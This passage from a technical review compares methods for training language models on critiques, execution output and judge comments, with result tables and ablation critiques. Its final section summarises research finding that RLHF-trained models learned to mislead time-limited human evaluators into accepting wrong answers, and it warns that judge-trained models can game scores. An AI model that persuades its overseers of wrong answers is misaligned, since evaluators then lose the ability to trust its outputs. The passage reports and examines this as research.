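$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-\bar R_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big]$$

Here y₁ is the second answer, x is the original problem without the critique, and R̄₀ is the mean reward of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers is correct and all four second answers are. GRPO would normally subtract the mean reward of the second answers, which gives each of them an advantage of zero. Subtracting R̄₀ instead gives each an advantage of +0.75, so the model still learns from the successful revisions.

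The formula has no importance ratio, although the model generated y₁ with the critique in its context and the update treats y₁ as an answer to x alone. An exact correction would multiply the ratios for all the tokens, and the product could become very large. Song and colleagues found that training was less stable with a ratio, even a clipped one, so a programmer who added one to correct the formula would probably get worse results.

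The second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer:

$$J(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(\text{critique}\mid x,y)\big]$$

J is the expected reward over both attempts, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The program treats the answer y as a constant.

The table shows first-attempt scores without critiques, all from the last checkpoint.

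| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO data | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath data | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
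| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, two-attempt GRPO captured nearly all of the gain, so the new objectives added little there. The table does not show how much results varied across seeds. One-attempt GRPO also trained without the 235B critic, so part of its deficit may come from lacking a stronger model's knowledge.

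Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. With this change, RLTF-SD did worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves, which is good evidence that it used the content of the critiques. The paper's main text links to a project website but not to code.

### The same method with another critic

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) re-implemented RLTF-FM to compare it with their own method, and released their code. They used GPT-4o as the critic, a prediction weight of 0.2, and 4,000 mathematics problems. They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B. Each score is the average of five runs, using the best validation checkpoint from each run.

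| Average over eight benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

RLTF-FM trailed GRPO by 0.5 points on one model and led by 1.5 on the other. On MATH-500 alone, it was 1.0 point behind and 0.3 ahead, whereas the original paper reported leads of 4.1 and 7.8 points over one-attempt GRPO. These results show that the advantage in mathematics does not appear in every setup. They are not a failed reproduction of the original result, because the critic, the models and the data all changed together. The comparison also leaves out the puzzles, where the original gains were largest.

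The critic is one likely reason. Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with four sources of critiques. GRPO, which uses none, scored 61.2%.

| Critic | SDPO | RLTF-FM | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, the untrained model itself | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

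Changing the critic moved RLTF-FM's score by 4.4 points, nearly three times its lead over GRPO with the best critic. With the smallest critic, all three competing methods fell below GRPO. A team that uses a small critic to save money could therefore conclude that a sound method doesn't work.

MulFeRL uses critiques only when all eight responses to a problem fail. The model then generates new responses with a critique inserted at the start of its reasoning, for up to two rounds. If only some of the new responses are correct, the program applies GRPO to them. If all are correct, GRPO has no signal, so the program compares them with the failed responses from the previous round. The reward still comes from the verifier, so a bad critique wastes computation but can't make a wrong answer count as right.

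Holding test-time conditions fixed helps show how much the wording of critiques contributes to training. In the following comparison, every model got one retry after being told only whether its answer was correct.

| Feedback during training | MulFeRL, Qwen2.5-7B | Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MulFeRL, Qwen3-4B | Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 43.1% | 43.0% | 64.4% | 63.7% |
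| Full critiques | 47.3% | 43.2% | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Full critiques added more than 4 points for MulFeRL but almost nothing for Critique-GRPO, which trains on seven first attempts and one revision per problem. Critique-GRPO's lead over GRPO may therefore come mostly from the chance to revise rather than from the advice in the critique. Li and colleagues invented one of these methods and re-implemented the other, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

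### Testing whether the content matters

Putting feedback in the teacher's prompt can improve the student even if the method makes no use of the feedback's content. The extra text may change the style or length of the teacher's predictions, and that change alone may help the student. The natural test is to do two more training runs, one without feedback and one with feedback from a different problem. The mismatched feedback has the usual length, format and vocabulary but no useful information about the current problem. If it works as well as the correct feedback, the content did not produce the gain.

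Adhinarta and colleagues applied this test to On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026). Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. In OPSD, the student has thinking off. The teacher is the same model with thinking on, and it is also given a worked solution. The student could therefore be learning from the solution, the thinking mode or both.

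The ablation tested each setting of the teacher's thinking mode with three kinds of solution. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three mathematics competitions, four seeds and 12 responses per problem.

| Teacher's thinking | Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested with thinking off | Student tested with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct one | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| On | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
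| On | Another problem's | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Off | Correct one | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Off | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| Off | Another problem's | 19.1% | 64.9% |
| Untrained model | | 19.3% | 63.1% |

With a thinking teacher, showing the correct solution was no better than showing a solution to the wrong problem, and showing no solution was 11.5 points better than showing the correct one. With a non-thinking teacher, the student hardly improved on the untrained model when tested with thinking off. Turning on the teacher's thinking added 17.3 points, averaged over the three kinds of solution. The same change added 7.6 points for the 1.7B model, 22.9 for the 4B model and 28.9 for the 14B model.

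The students' responses support this explanation. Students whose teachers had thinking on wrote responses about three to six times as long as the untrained model's. Up to 69.9% of these responses contained a marker closing a thinking block that was already closed, compared with at most 6.7% when the teacher had thinking off. The students had apparently learned to think in a mode meant for direct answers.

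OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its thinking and instruct models are separate. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.6 points from distilling itself and 13.8 from distilling Olmo-3-7B-Think, averaged over the kinds of solution. Adhinarta and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Shrestha and Tessier, who trace OPSD's gains to the thinking mode.

One weakness is that the scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same three competitions. Choosing it that way could affect small differences, but it can't plausibly explain a difference of 17 points. With thinking on, the original paper's main test, all six versions scored within a point of one another and only about 2 points above the untrained model.

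OPSD did improve the scores, but the explanation of the gains is faulty. A team could mistakenly pair solutions with the wrong problems, still reproduce the gains, and never notice the bug. If the team then moved OPSD to a model without a thinking mode, most of the benefit would probably disappear.

### Comparing self-distillation with the policy gradient

The case for self-distillation rests partly on an idealised teacher:

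$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This teacher raises the probability of responses with high rewards, β controls how strongly, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moving the student towards it gives the update

$$-\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

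The constant log Z drops out because the average of ∇log π is zero. This leaves the policy gradient multiplied by 1/β, so learning from this teacher would improve the reward directly.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether real teachers come close to this ideal. They computed each method's gradient on training problems and measured its cosine similarity to GRPO's gradient on held-out problems. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. A small enough training step with the method should raise the held-out reward if the similarity is positive and lower it if the similarity is negative.

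| Training gradient, Qwen3-8B | Similarity to the held-out policy gradient |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, GRPO with thinking off | +0.118 ± 0.050 |
| Mathematics, supervised fine-tuning | −0.075 ± 0.031 |
| Mathematics, six versions of OPSD | −0.172 to −0.157 |
| Coding, GRPO | +0.121 ± 0.011 |
| Coding, SDPO | −0.167 ± 0.063 |

All 24 OPSD gradients on the four Qwen3 models pointed away from the held-out policy gradient. On Olmo, alignment was slightly positive for both GRPO and OPSD, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For coding, SDPO was less aligned than GRPO on all three models tested, which fits its failure to improve performance on unseen coding problems.

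The measurement describes only the first small step from the untrained model, and it predicts the final score poorly. Supervised fine-tuning also had a negative similarity, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's thinking-off average from 19.3% to 50.0%, more than any version of OPSD did. The negative values are evidence that these teachers are far from the ideal one, but they don't show that training on them must fail.

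### When the feedback comes from running code

Execution output seems less open to doubt than a critique because it comes from running the program. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested whether it helps a model write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. The test software compiles each kernel, checks its output and measures its speed. Barnes used a version of SDPO to adapt a 120B model to five tasks. In one setup, the teacher saw a correct solution from the same batch, if there was one, along with the compilation result, speed and error messages. The other setup was "prompt-only". The table shows the share of kernels that were correct and faster than the reference.

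| Teacher | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% ± 8.6 |
| Prompt-only | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% ± 7.6 |

The standard deviations are twice the gap between the means, but the prompt-only version scored 3 to 5 points higher with every seed, so a large benefit from feedback is unlikely on these tasks. Barnes suggests that the measured speeds already gave the model enough information, and cautions that results might differ with smaller models or harder tasks.

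A less interesting possible explanation is that the experiment in effect compares feedback with no training at all. The paper does not specify what input the prompt-only teacher received. If its prompt and weights were the same as the student's, their predictions would match and training would change almost nothing. With seed 42, the model scored 37.5% before any adaptation, close to the prompt-only result. The experiment also has no positive control. The paper lists its settings but does not link to code.

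Showing a model its failure can make the failure more likely to recur. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and released the code and data. Each model saw a failed tool call followed by its error message. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two others.

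Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Having the failed call in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text, regardless of what the message said. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect in the tool-calling tests.

These experiments involved no training, and larger models within a family copied less, but the results point to a risk in self-distillation. In Li and colleagues' version of SDPO, the teacher reads the student's response and a critique, then scores that same response. If the teacher copies, it will give the response a high probability even where the critique identifies an error, and the student will learn to repeat the mistake. A team can check for this before training by comparing the teacher's probability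 of failed responses with and without the feedback. If the feedback raises that probability, the teacher's prompt needs changing.

#### Distributional DAgger

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, report better results from execution feedback. They argue that the usual self-distillation loss can lower the reward even when the teacher is better than the student. Suppose there are three possible answers:

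| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The average reward is 0.40 for the student and 0.505 for the teacher. SDPO's reverse KL divergence heavily penalises the student for choosing the mediocre answer because the teacher almost never gives it. An idealised small step (a natural-gradient step) moves 43% of the probability taken from the mediocre answer to the excellent one and 57% to the bad one, so the average reward falls.

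Their method, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy from teacher to student instead:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The inner sum is over possible next tokens v. In the example, this loss moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's. The excellent answer then gets 77% of the probability taken from the mediocre one, and the average reward rises. Unlike SDPO's gradient, DistIL's also credits or blames an early token for disagreements with the teacher later in the response.

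Agrawal and colleagues report that DistIL outperformed GRPO, SDPO and OPSD in science, coding and difficult mathematics, using feedback that ranged from final-answer correctness to execution traces and full solutions. In science with Qwen3-8B, it was also more stable than SDPO, whose best-of-16 score in biology fell after about 100 steps. They released their code, so another team can check whether the coding result holds when the data are split by problem, which removed SDPO's advantage.

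The theory assumes that the feedback makes the teacher better than the student, and the OPSD ablation calls that assumption into question. Changing the divergence may not be enough either. Agrawal and colleagues describe OPSD's loss as Jensen–Shannon divergence, but Adhinarta and colleagues describe it as forward KL. With a fixed teacher, forward KL has the same per-token gradient as DistIL's cross-entropy, apart from OPSD's clipping. If OPSD did use forward KL, it already had this part of DistIL and still made no use of the solutions. Training DistIL with mismatched feedback would show whether its gains depend on the feedback's content.

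### Judges instead of verifiers

Simulating people is one of many tasks that have no verifier. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained an 8B Qwen3 model to play characters, make students' typical mistakes and predict what people believe. In their method, DITTO, a language-model judge scores each response and writes comments on it. The model is then given the comments and writes a second response. GRPO trains the model on both responses together, treating each as an answer to the original prompt, and a further update trains it to use comments. The researchers released their code, model and data.

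The average score over ten tasks rose from 0.533 before training to 0.678 with GRPO and 0.726 with DITTO. DITTO scored higher than GRPO on eight tasks, though by only 0.01 on two of them. It scored slightly lower on role play with literary characters (0.512 vs. 0.541) and on simulating students' mistakes (0.56 vs. 0.58).

When language models serve as judges in both training and testing, a model can learn to earn higher scores without becoming more like a person, so the results on tasks with fixed answers are the most convincing. On ToMi, which asks what characters in a story believe, DITTO scored 0.93 and GRPO 0.82. On LifeChoices, which asks what a fictional character decided, the scores were 0.80 and 0.69. These results suggest that written feedback can help outside mathematics and code. Training DITTO with comments taken from other responses would show how much the comments themselves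 contributed.

Human judges can also reward the wrong thing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and released their code. After training, the rate at which people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. The paper concludes that training on human feedback had made the models more persuasive but not more accurate.

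A later critique of the paper objects to what the reward models and judges could see. A reward model that lacks the relevant part of a passage can't reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so training would favour plausible answers even if people with the full passage would have marked them down. The result would then show what happens when judges lack information, and would be weaker evidence about human feedback in general.

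A team can settle this by retraining with reward models that receive the complete passage or program specification, then giving people the same material and time as before. If people still accept more wrong answers, missing information in the reward models was not the main cause. Any team that replaces a verifier with a judge should also save the judge's exact input for each response, including where the software cut the text off.
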